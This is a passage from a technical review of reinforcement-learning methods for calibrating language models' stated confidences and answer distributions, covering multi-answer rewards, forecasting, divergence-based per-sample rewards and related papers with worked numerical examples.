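| Qwen2.5-7B: RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B: RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B: RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

Lee and Lee credit the improvement to the model taking account of flaws in its reasoning. At least part of it may have a simpler explanation in the reward, which penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Because the two confidences are linked, this penalty also lowers confidence in the answer. If both penalties have weight 1, the best confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time is 0.7/1.21, or about 58%. The reward therefore favours understatement, which lowers ECE wherever a model is still overconfident, as these models were on unfamiliar tasks. A uniform shift of this kind does not change AUROC, which on those tasks was 0.54 under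 both methods for Qwen2.5-7B and rose only from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B.

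## Responses that state several answers with probabilities

Under RLCR, the best policy in the 70/30 class always answers A, so a user never sees B. A response could instead state both answers, as in "A 70%, B 30%". This is still a single sample, so an ordinary per-sample reward can score the whole response once the correct answer is known. Some deterministic policy is still optimal, but this now does no harm because the response it repeats contains the whole distribution. Stating 70/30 every time also minimizes expected Brier loss on this class.

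### Multi-answer reinforcement learning

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains models to write such lists. The prompt tells the model to consider why each candidate could be right or wrong, and then to write exactly K distinct answers in numbered fields. With z_i = 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 otherwise, the basic reward is the number of correct candidates, Σ z_i. A response that repeats an answer gets zero reward, so the model gains nothing by listing the most likely answer K times.

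If a question has only one correct answer, the reward is 1 when the list contains it and 0 otherwise. The paper equates this reward with pass@K, but a list can do better than K independent samples. In the 70/30 class, a list of A and B always contains the correct answer, while two independent samples contain it at most 79% of the time because they are often the same.

A second version adds a confidence c_i for each candidate and subtracts the average Brier loss:

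R = Σ z_i − (1/K) Σ (c_i − z_i)².

With K = 1 this is RLCR, and the same reasoning applies to each candidate. A candidate's expected contribution to the reward is highest when c_i is its true probability of being correct, and that maximum rises with the true probability. The best response therefore lists the K most likely answers with their true probabilities. Because each squared error has a weight of only 1/K, the learning signal is also stronger than under RLCR on hard questions. At K = 3 and a stated confidence of 5%, the reward is 0.70 higher for a correct candidate than for a wrong one, compared with 0.10 higher under RLCR.

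### Three diagnoses and their Brier loss

One of the paper's test cases is a 61-year-old man with chronic lung disease who has a fever, stabbing chest pain and a cough that brings up blood. The trained model named three diagnoses. The reference list for this case has nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism.

| Diagnosis | Stated confidence | On the reference list | Squared error |
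|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 45% | no | 0.2025 |
| Pneumonia | 35% | yes | 0.4225 |
| Tuberculosis | 20% | yes | 0.6400 |

The average Brier loss is 0.42. With two correct candidates, the reward is 2 − 0.42 = 1.58. Stating 67% for each diagnosis would have cut the loss to 0.22. The model's confidences add up to 100%, as if only one diagnosis could count as correct, although several can.

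The example also shows that the meaning of a stated probability depends on the labels. The reference list is a differential diagnosis, a set of conditions that are plausible given the symptoms. A calibrated 45% means a 45% chance that the list includes pulmonary embolism. A doctor would probably read it as the chance that the patient has the condition, which the reward doesn't train the model to estimate.

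### Coverage, token cost and calibration

The experiments used Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three tasks: medical cases from the DDXPlus dataset, HotpotQA questions with one or both relevant paragraphs removed, and short programming problems from MBPP. The baselines were models trained to give one answer and sampled three times per question.

| Task | Training | Coverage | First answer correct | ECE, first answer | Tokens for three answers |
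|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Correctness, one answer | 0.62 | 50% | 0.34 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Correctness, three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 0.16 | 677 |
| DDXPlus | RLCR, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | RLCR, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, one answer | 0.17 | 19% | 0.48 | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.38 | 544 |
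| HotpotQA | RLCR, one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | Correctness, one answer | 0.98 | 29% | 0.56 | 512 |
| MBPP | Correctness, three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 0.54 | 235 |
| MBPP | RLCR, one answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP | RLCR, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

Coverage measures how many correct answers a set of three contains. The paper's formula defines it as a share of the set, but the MBPP values above 1 can only be counts, so coverage is safe to compare only within a task. Even within HotpotQA, one figure looks wrong, because the first row has a coverage of 0.17 and an accuracy of 19%. Three samples can't contain the correct answer less often than one of them gives it.

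Multi-answer training raised coverage on every task. Part of the gain came from the prompt alone. On DDXPlus, the model trained for one correct answer reached a coverage of 0.67 when the researchers asked it for three. Multi-answer training also lowered the accuracy of the first answer on DDXPlus by 8 to 12 percentage points. On MBPP the first answer improved a great deal, but the baseline was weak, since the untrained model, prompted for three answers, already got 34% to 37% of its first answers right.

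A response that listed three answers used 35% to 57% as many tokens as three separate samples, because separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning. This saving matters only to someone who needs several answers. On DDXPlus, one sample from the model trained to give a single correct answer takes about 400 tokens, compared with 677 for a list. Separate samples can also run in parallel.

The weakness of RLCR's three-answer version is calibration on HotpotQA, where the first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the original RLCR. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the lists contained the correct answer. Training could in principle have corrected this but did not, possibly in part because the incentive was small. If each of three candidates has a 9% chance of being correct, stating 33% for each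 lowers the expected reward by only 0.06, whereas another correct candidate adds about 1.

### Probability for answers not on the list

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) prompt the model for all plausible answers, with probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, the prompt includes "None of the above" as an entry for the leftover probability. In training, a response whose probabilities don't add up to 1 gets a reward of −1. They say only that the rest of the reward follows RLCR, which would score just the top answer and its probability. If so, the reward doesn't determine how the model should divide the remaining probability among the other candidates.

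They trained Qwen3-4B to give a single confidence, two guesses or a full distribution, and compared the results. On open-ended questions, accuracy was nearly equal across the three formats, but ECE was 0.254 with a single confidence, 0.153 with two guesses and 0.093 with a full distribution. AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.75 for all three, so on these questions the full distribution brought confidence closer to accuracy without getting better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On multiple-choice questions, the full distribution improved both measures over a single confidence, lowering ECE from 0.318 to 0.180 and raising AUROC from 0.624 to 0.705.

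Removing the "None of the above" entry raised the ECE of the untrained Qwen3-4B on open-ended questions from 0.331 to 0.501. The format suited mathematics less well, because a chain of calculation usually leads to one result and offers no natural alternatives. Before training, asking for a distribution instead of a single confidence lowered accuracy on olympiad problems from 73.4% to 67.0%, but reinforcement learning made up the loss.

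### Stated probabilities and sampled frequencies

As with RLCR, these rewards don't make the stated probabilities match how often the model would sample each answer, because the formula doesn't include the answer distribution q. A model can write "A 70%, B 30%" when prompted for a list and still answer A every time it is prompted for a single answer. The two distributions would agree if both were calibrated on the same information, but calibrating q requires a separate incentive. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* presents its lists as a way to explore a model's internal distribution, but its calibration measures compare confidence only with correctness.

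Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, built a test of how well a summary describes a model's answer distribution. They draw 50 answers from the model and obtain a summary. They then sample a new answer, hide one word and have a second model predict the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary carries the same information as the samples, the two predictions should agree. Their metric, SelfReflect, averages the distance between the two predictions over many words and answers. It scored a complete summary as better than one that left out some possibilities in 94% of cases, compared with 48% for a language model asked to rate the summaries.

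Even strong reasoning models did badly when they had to describe their own distribution directly, but they did well when they were first given a set of their own sampled answers to summarize. The conference version, *SelfReflect* (2026), adds that explicit fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, got more encouraging results for single confidences. DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence, but its confidence became much more useful when the researchers forced a long chain of thought before the answer. This is consistent with a model having to go through the alternatives before it can report on them, though it doesn't show that the reported numbers equal the sampling frequencies.

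Nor would a match be enough, because a faithful report of a misconception that fills 90% of the samples is still badly calibrated.

### Long texts scored through a reader

A paragraph makes many claims, so it has no single correctness to score. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, scored it by its effect on a reader. The model writes a paragraph z on a topic. The reader then gets a related question x, which the model has not seen, and uses the paragraph to form a forecast p̂ over possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithmic score of that forecast,

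r(z) = ln p̂(correct answer | x, z).

Suppose a paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on antibiotic A and 30% on B. The reward is −0.51 if A is correct and −1.20 if B is. A second paragraph that leads the reader to put 99% on A and 0.5% on B gets a reward of −0.01 if A is correct and −5.30 if B is. If the true chances are 60% and 30%, the second paragraph gets a much lower reward on average.

There is no obvious way for confidence reward hacking to occur here, even though the score is logarithmic and has no separate term for correctness. The question comes from a dataset, so the model can't choose an easy falsehood and assign it low confidence. If the model writes a deliberately useless paragraph, the reader has to guess the answer and the score is low.

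Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs per topic from Llama 2 7B and had another language model merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how many samples made each claim. Fine-tuning Llama on the merged paragraphs tied its stated confidence to these sampled frequencies. They then used reinforcement learning to optimize the reader's score instead, with language models in place of a human reader. In both human and automated evaluations, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factuality, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to other question sets and to biographies, a task the model had not trained on.

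The guarantee covers the simulated reader's forecasts rather than the text. If the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 95%, the policy will learn to write "probably" only where 95% is right, which will mislead a human reader who takes it to mean 70%.

Later methods have mostly moved to formats that need no reader, such as the short answers with explicit numbers in RLCR and multi-answer training, which a program can score directly. SelfReflect returned to free text, but used it for measurement. Its negative result on fine-tuning is also relevant to the first training step, because better calibration against facts doesn't show that the merged paragraphs taught Llama to describe its own distribution.

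### Forecasts of chance events

In forecasting, the response is a probability. Someone asks whether a team will win, the model states p̂, and the outcome o is later recorded as 1 if the team wins and 0 if it doesn't. The reward can be −(p̂ − o)². It needs no correctness term, because the question is fixed and the model can't swap it for an easier one.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a proper score to train Qwen3-32B to forecast events whose outcomes were already known, showing it only information from before those outcomes. The model's Brier loss fell by 27% and its calibration error by half. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the approach to agents that look up information and forecast the same event on several dates. It shows that the objective remains proper as long as no information about the outcome leaks in. Penalties for badly formatted responses don't change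 the optimum if some optimal policy also follows the format rules.

Noise makes it difficult to tell which stated probabilities are more accurate. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. A forecast of 70% has a Brier loss 0.04 lower on average than a forecast of 90%, but the 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. The 70% forecast's average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent outcomes.

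Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate, at any point in an NFL game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding each forecast against the result of that game made calibration worse. They argue that a single result is a noisy target that pulls the policy towards whatever happened, and that when the model reasoned before forecasting, optimizing the final number made its reasoning incoherent.

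They changed both parts. The new target is the win rate in past games that reached a similar state. In the example above, a target of 0.70 gives the 70% forecast its advantage of 0.04 every time. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model forecast directly or masked the policy gradient, which is a sum over the tokens of a response. The mask removes the terms for the reasoning tokens, so the reward changes only how the model writes the forecast.

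With direct forecasts, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general model without this training. Measured by Brier loss, its forecasts were only as good overall as those of the stronger model and a simple statistical table, and slightly worse than the market's. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's lead to live information from the game. The masked version kept reasoning that supported its forecasts.

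Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that such training can produce calibrated forecasts of chance events, even from single outcomes, though Singh and colleagues wrote a year later that nobody had studied the question. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded each prediction by its logarithmic score against one experimental result. Standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, gave an ECE of 0.292. Removing that division lowered ECE to 0.036, and PPO and RLOO, which don't divide either, did about as well.

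A small calculation shows how the division causes the harm. In this example, an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the responses in a group give 70% while the other half give 90%. The table shows the advantage of the 90% forecast under the Brier loss.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

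Overconfidence changes the reward only slightly when the forecast comes true, but lowers it a lot when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates equally large in both cases, so the more frequent outcome determines the direction of training and the policy moves towards the overconfident forecast of 90%. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation with a logarithmic reward, GRPO led the policy to give the highest available probability to every event more likely than not, and the lowest to the rest.

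In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) reports that models trained on resolved questions ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy then used prices from the prediction market Polymarket as targets, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In a note added in October 2026, Levy concedes that the experiments on outcomes kept the division by the standard deviation, which weakens them as evidence against outcome rewards. But the division pushes forecasts towards the extremes, so it doesn't readily explain a collapse to 50%. Noise and small training runs remain plausible causes.

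Using win rates and market prices as training targets reduces noise but limits what a model can learn. Under the win-rate reward, the best forecast is the win rate, even if the prompt includes the news that the quarterback has just left injured. Game results are far noisier targets, but over many games they reward a model for using that information.

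## Turning a target distribution into rewards for single samples

Rewards for stated probabilities do not determine how often the model samples each answer. Training can control those frequencies directly if someone specifies a target distribution. For example, a model asked for a random day of the week should give each day one time in seven. A single reply of "Tuesday" is acceptable, and an error is visible only across many replies, such as when 60 out of 100 are "Tuesday". The reward for one sample therefore has to depend on the other samples.

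### From a divergence to a reward

Let f assign each response y to a category z, such as the answer it gives or the language it is written in. Let q(z) be the probability that a sampled response falls in category z. If the categories are answers, q is the answer distribution. Let t(z) be the target probability, and let D be a divergence, which measures how far q is from t and is zero when they are equal.

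The identity behind the policy gradient also turns the gradient of one category's probability into an average over samples:

∇q(z) = E[ 1{f(y) = z} · ∇ln π(y | x) ],

where 1{f(y) = z} is 1 if the response is in category z and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the direction that lowers D fastest is

−∇D = −Σ ∂D/∂q(z) · ∇q(z) = E[ R(f(y)) · ∇ln π(y | x) ], with R(z) = −∂D/∂q(z).

The right-hand side is an ordinary policy gradient in which each sample receives the reward R of its category. R(z) is the rate at which D falls as category z becomes more likely. Adding the same constant to every category's reward is equivalent to changing the baseline, so it leaves the gradient unchanged.

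*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026; work done at Meta) derives the rewards for four divergences, with constants chosen so that every reward is zero when q equals t. In the table, m is the average of t and q.

| Divergence | Definition | Reward for category z |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ½ Σ (q(z) − t(z))² | t(z) − q(z) |
| Forward KL | Σ t(z) ln(t(z)/q(z)) | t(z)/q(z) − 1 |
| Reverse KL | Σ q(z) ln(q(z)/t(z)) | ln t(z) − ln q(z) |
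| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(t ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m) | ½ (ln m(z) − ln q(z)) |

Likelihood training minimizes forward KL. Reverse KL is large when the model puts probability on a category that the target excludes. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

Each sample still gets its own reward, but that reward depends on q, so the objective applies to the whole distribution. The earlier proof that some deterministic policy is always optimal doesn't apply here, because it assumed fixed rewards, whereas here a category loses reward as it becomes too common. In practice, training recomputes R at every step from the frequencies in the sampled group, which introduces errors when the group is small.

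### A group of sixteen

Suppose the target gives five categories 20% each, and a group of 16 responses contains them 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 times. With the group's frequencies in place of q, the rewards are:

| Times seen | Share | Squared error | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.92 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
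| 1 | 6.25% | 0.14 | 2.20 | 1.16 | 0.37 |

All four rewards have the same signs, but they differ in how much they favour rare categories. Under squared error, the reward for a response in the rarest category is less than half the size of the penalty for a response in the most common category. Under forward KL, the reward is almost four times the size of the penalty.

The total push on a category's log-weight is its share multiplied by the difference between its reward and the group's average reward. Under forward KL, the average reward is zero when all the categories are present, so the push is q(z) · (t(z)/q(z) − 1) = t(z) − q(z). Supervised training on examples drawn from the target gives the same push. If one of five categories has shrunk to 1% and the other four share the rest equally, the push on the small one is 0.19 under forward KL and about 0.002 under squared error, so squared error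 can take a very long time to restore a category that has nearly disappeared.

### Choosing from a list

The squared-error reward appeared before its derivation. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2025), Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues asked commercial models 100 times to select one country from a list. ChatGPT-4o chose Japan in 75% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose Japan in 87%, and Gemini 2.5 chose Germany in 82%. Shuffling the list before each request hardly changed how often ChatGPT-4o chose Japan, but Gemini 2.5 then chose Germany in only 48% of its responses.

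Group-aware policy optimization (GAPO) gives a valid response the reward 1 − (share of its item in the group − 1/L), where L is the number of items on the list, and gives an invalid response −1. Kulkarni and colleagues later showed that, apart from a constant, the reward for a valid response is the squared-error reward with a uniform target.

Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on random lists of 4 to 12 items and tested them on lists from new categories. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from a uniform distribution was below 0.1 for the trained models and above 0.3 for all the other models. Training also made answers more varied when the request didn't include a list. When asked 500 times for an item from a category such as cities, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, compared with 24 before training.

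The effect on accuracy was mixed. On GSM8K, exact-match accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2%, but accuracy with more lenient answer extraction rose from 86.5% to 90.5%. The model had probably become less consistent in its formatting without getting worse at arithmetic. On the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.6%.

### Matching a target while solving problems

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on tasks where correctness matters, unlike picking from a list, where any valid item is acceptable. For GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, the categories were solutions written in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French. For the programming problems in CodeContests, they were solutions in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target was uniform across the five languages. The other, a peaked target, excluded English and Chinese, or Python and C++ in the code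 task, and gave each of the remaining three languages a third.

Left alone, the model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so the group would have contained no other category to reward. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages. They then ran GRPO with 16 responses per problem and combined correctness with the distributional reward in two ways:

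- additive: α · correctness + (1 − α) · R, with α between 0.55 and 0.9;
- gated: correctness · (1 + λR), so that a wrong response always earns zero.

The additive form can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. In the group of sixteen, with forward KL and α = 0.55, a wrong solution in the rarest language gets 0.45 × 2.2 = 0.99, while a correct one in the most common language gets 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.28. At α = 0.9, the correct solution gets the higher reward, 0.84 against 0.22.

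Training on correctness alone moved the model away from an even mix. It settled mainly on Chinese for GSM8K, Spanish for MATH and Python for CodeContests. Every run with a uniform target ended closer to an even mix than any correctness-only run. On the two mathematics datasets, the median divergences for all four rewards were below 0.008, too close together to rank the rewards.

The differences between the rewards were clearer with the peaked target. The table gives the median divergence from that target for two rewards, and the range of median pass@1 across all four rewards and both targets.

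| Dataset | Squared error | Reverse KL | Pass@1 with a target | Pass@1, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.006 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 0.029 | 0.007 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 0.095 | 0.006 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

Training to match a target lowered pass@1 by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with correctness-only training. Compared with the fine-tuned starting model, pass@1 changed by between −0.2 and +10.4 points. Part of the drop relative to correctness-only training comes from the targets themselves. The starting model solved 46.5% of the CodeContests problems it attempted in C++ and 15.1% of those it attempted in Go, so a target that moves solutions from C++ to Go will usually lower accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from changes within each language, because the model chooses which problems to solve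 in which language.

That freedom also limits what the fit shows, because the language shares were computed over all 800 test responses of a run, four for each of 200 problems. A policy that always solved one problem in Hindi and the next in French could match the target overall without mixing languages on any problem. The training reward counts languages within each problem's group of responses, but the reported fit doesn't test whether the model learned to mix them there. For uncertainty about answers, the distribution on each question is what matters.

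No reward was best in every case. With no other reward, on a synthetic task with five valid options per question, forward KL came closest to the target but produced more invalid answers than squared error. When the prompt listed the options and the target was uniform, forward KL's divergence from it on new topics was 0.047, compared with 0.090 for squared error. Without the list in the prompt, the divergences rose to 0.141 and 0.205, and between 11% and 19% of the answers were invalid.

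Squared error usually fitted the target distribution worst. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that it does not make up for this with better accuracy, although they also report that it kept a higher pass@1 than the other rewards on the peaked target. The weight on correctness affected the fit about as much as the choice of divergence, so small differences between the other three rewards mean little.

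In some runs, a language in the target fell below 2% of responses. At 2%, a language is missing from 72% of groups of 16, and a response can't be rewarded if it isn't sampled. If all 16 responses use the same language, they get the same distributional reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average, so nothing in training brings back the missing languages. The initial fine-tuning made losing a language less likely but didn't prevent it.

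### A target distribution as a second player

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) derives per-sample rewards differently. It starts with a convex loss on the answer distribution and adds the usual penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π₀), for moving away from the starting model. At any point, a convex function equals the highest of its tangent planes. Each tangent plane is linear in the answer probabilities, so using it as the objective amounts to giving each answer a fixed reward. Minimizing the penalized loss is therefore equivalent to a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the tangent plane that gives that policy the highest loss.

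They write the second player's rewards as β ln u(a), where u is an auxiliary distribution over answers. For a fixed u, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · u(answer of y),

and they prove that the policy at the game's equilibrium also solves the original problem. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the players. It estimates the best u from a group of samples, then updates the policy with GRPO.

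The auxiliary distribution u generally differs from the policy's target distribution. Suppose the starting model answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the goal is an even split. The product π₀ · u gives A and B equal weight when u assigns 20% to A and 80% to B. If u were 50/50, both answers would earn the same reward and the policy would stay at 80/20.

Different losses give different rewards. Maximizing entropy gives an answer a reward of −ln(its share of the group). Minimizing the probability that two samples agree gives it a reward of 1 minus its share. Matching a specified distribution gives the reverse-KL reward from the table of divergences. The framework can also be used to sharpen the distribution. In their experiments, Mohri and colleagues rewarded agreement among the model's answers to a question and its paraphrase, without using reference answers. This raised accuracy on GSM8K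 by 3 to 9 percentage points for three models with about 3 billion parameters, but gains from sharpening are not evidence about calibration. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Zhong, 2026) extends the game to other divergences and corrects for the bias that small groups introduce.

If the goal is a fixed set of proportions, one can also compute suitable rewards once, before training. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, look for the policy closest to the starting model for which the average of some statistic h(y) has a chosen value. Its form is

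π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(α h(y)),

which is the optimum of KL-penalized training with the fixed reward α h(y) and a penalty weight of 1. One of their examples is a story prompt about a lawyer, where Gemma-2-9B made the lawyer a woman only 18% of the time. If the lawyer were a man in all the other stories, a reward of α = ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52 for a female lawyer would bring the share to exactly 50%. A per-sample reward can therefore produce a chosen mixture, but only together with the penalty, and only if α fits the starting frequencies.

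Smith and colleagues estimate α from samples of the starting model. In their simulations, this estimation usually had no solution with more than about 30 constraints. Their alternative, which minimizes the squared error of the average plus a small KL penalty, worked with up to a thousand. In simulations with batches of 100, both methods removed 80–90% of the error for a category that started at 1%, but only about half for one that started at 0.1%.

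Both methods reduced the gender imbalance in the stories when one model was trained for several professions at once. For six professions left out of training, the squared-error version significantly improved the balance for four and worsened it for two, so success on the trained prompts doesn't guarantee the right proportions on other prompts.

### One reward for a whole set

A third approach, *set reinforcement learning*, uses a function f(y₁, …, yₙ) to give a single reward to n responses sampled for the same prompt, and the policy gradient applies that reward to all of them. Pass@k fits this form. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) requires that no fixed per-sample reward have the same expected value as f under every policy. Averaging f over the other n − 1 responses always gives a reward for the first response, but that reward changes with the policy.

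Squared error is a set reward for pairs. Pay two responses in categories z₁ and z₂

½ t(z₁) + ½ t(z₂) − ½ · 1{z₁ = z₂}.

The expected reward is Σ t(z)q(z) − ½ Σ q(z)². This equals a constant minus half the squared error between q and t, so it is highest when q = t. If the first response is z, its reward averaged over the second response is ½ (t(z) − q(z)) plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is half the squared-error reward.

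Orney and colleagues draw N responses, form subsets of size n and score each subset, which takes less compute than sampling many separate sets. The advantage of a response is the average score of the subsets that contain it, minus the average score of all subsets. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, up to a scale factor.

Their own set reward is the average correctness of the set multiplied by the diversity of its reasoning strategies, which another language model judges. It raised pass@k by up to 20% on mathematical test sets. To encourage exploration, it can deliberately reward wrong responses. For example, three of four responses might share a strategy, with two correct and one wrong, while the fourth is wrong but uses a new strategy. If a pair has diversity 1 when its strategies differ and 0 when they match, the fourth response gets an advantage of +0.17 and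 the two correct ones get 0. This may help the model find new solutions, but it doesn't make the frequency of an answer match its chance of being right.

### Where a target comes from

All of these methods need a target distribution, and the simplest case is when the request specifies one. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw random numbers from named distributions. Because the valid outputs can be listed, the training didn't need reinforcement learning. Suppose the target distribution gives 10, 11 and 20 probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each digit is one token. The first token should then be "1" with probability 80%, and after a "1" the next should be "0" with probability 62.5%. One version of the training used such token probabilities as targets, and the other drew numbers from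 the target distribution and trained on them with the usual logarithmic loss. With the same number of updates, the two versions' results were statistically indistinguishable.

The experiments covered twelve models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others. Training reduced the typical distance between the sampled numbers and the target distribution by a factor of two to four. The improvement extended to a mixture with four peaks, although no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. On open-ended requests for a random name or city, the number of first tokens that made up 90% of the probability grew by roughly 10 to 100 times. Arithmetic sometimes got worse, by an amount that varied between models.

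The method switches off reasoning, so the probability of each output is a product of a few token probabilities that training can set directly. When the category depends on a long chain of reasoning, nobody can list all the responses that lead to it. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore used sampled rewards for their mathematics problems.

Target distributions can also come from population statistics. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) set targets for gender, race and sentiment in texts about occupations. Some targets came from real-world statistics and others were uniform. A method that trained special steering tokens with a KL loss controlled the proportions reliably, but prompting and DPO did not.

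The target doesn't have to match real-world statistics. Smith and colleagues note that 41% of US attorneys were women in 2024, but they trained for parity. Targets of 41% and 50% are both defensible, and the training works the same way for either.

Divided opinion is a third source. If 70% of people prefer response B to response A, that split is the correct description. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trained judge models to state the share of annotators who would prefer B. It compared supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each to reinforcement learning with a Brier reward on 50,000 pairs with one label each, so both methods used 50,000 labels. One label per pair is enough in principle, because the Brier score is proper.

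| Model and method | Squared error from the preference share | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B: temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B: supervised, ten labels | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B: Brier reward, one label | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: supervised, ten labels | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Brier reward, one label | 0.089 | 0.102 |

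Temperature scaling, which adjusts the untrained model's probabilities with one fitted number, is a strong baseline. On Gemma it had a lower ECE than either kind of training. The single-label method did better than the ten-label one on both models, probably because it was trained on ten times as many pairs. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a known split, but not that the split matches what people think.

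### Diversity without calibration

Smith et al. and Baldelli et al. both use "calibration" to mean that the model's answer frequencies match a chosen target, rather than how often each answer is right. In the 70/30 class, a policy that gives each answer half the time matches a uniform target perfectly, but its frequencies are 20 percentage points away from how often each answer is right.

Rewards for diversity don't involve correctness. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a reward based on how often a story's genre, style and tone appear in its group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* combines a quality reward with a learned measure of difference in meaning. These rewards suit fiction, since no genre is the correct one, but answers to a factual question should vary only as much as the model's uncertainty justifies.

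An *entropy bonus* has the same limitation. It adds λ times the entropy −Σ q(a) ln q(a) to the expected correctness. In a class where A is correct for a share b of the questions and B for the rest, the best odds of A are exp((2b − 1)/λ). Setting λ = 0.47 gives exactly the right answer in the 70/30 class, but not elsewhere:

| Share of questions where A is correct | Best q(A) with λ = 0.47 |
|---|---|
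| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 100% | 89% |

Even when the model has learned that A is always right, this bonus makes it answer B 11% of the time. A smaller λ would reduce these errors but make the model overconfident on the 70/30 class.

Penalizing agreement between samples can reward calibration. Fan showed that subtracting half the probability that two samples agree turns pass@1 into a proper score. GAPO's frequency reward penalizes the same agreement, so it would reward calibration if it were applied to answers and weighted equally with correctness. Anschel and colleagues used it to even out choices among valid options, where there is no error rate to match.

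Sampling in proportion to reward sounds closer to calibration. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) train a policy to produce each response with a probability proportional to exp(βr), or to π₀ · exp(βr) when they start from an existing model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, adapt this method to large language models. The loss for a response is

(ln Z + ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) − βr)²,

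where Z again makes the target probabilities add up to one. An earlier method, FlowRL, trains a small network to predict ln Z. When Liu and colleagues analysed one of its runs, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. Replacing the network's output with random numbers did no harm, with an average accuracy of 36.2% compared with 35.6%. They estimate ln Z from the sampled group instead, which kept the gradients small.

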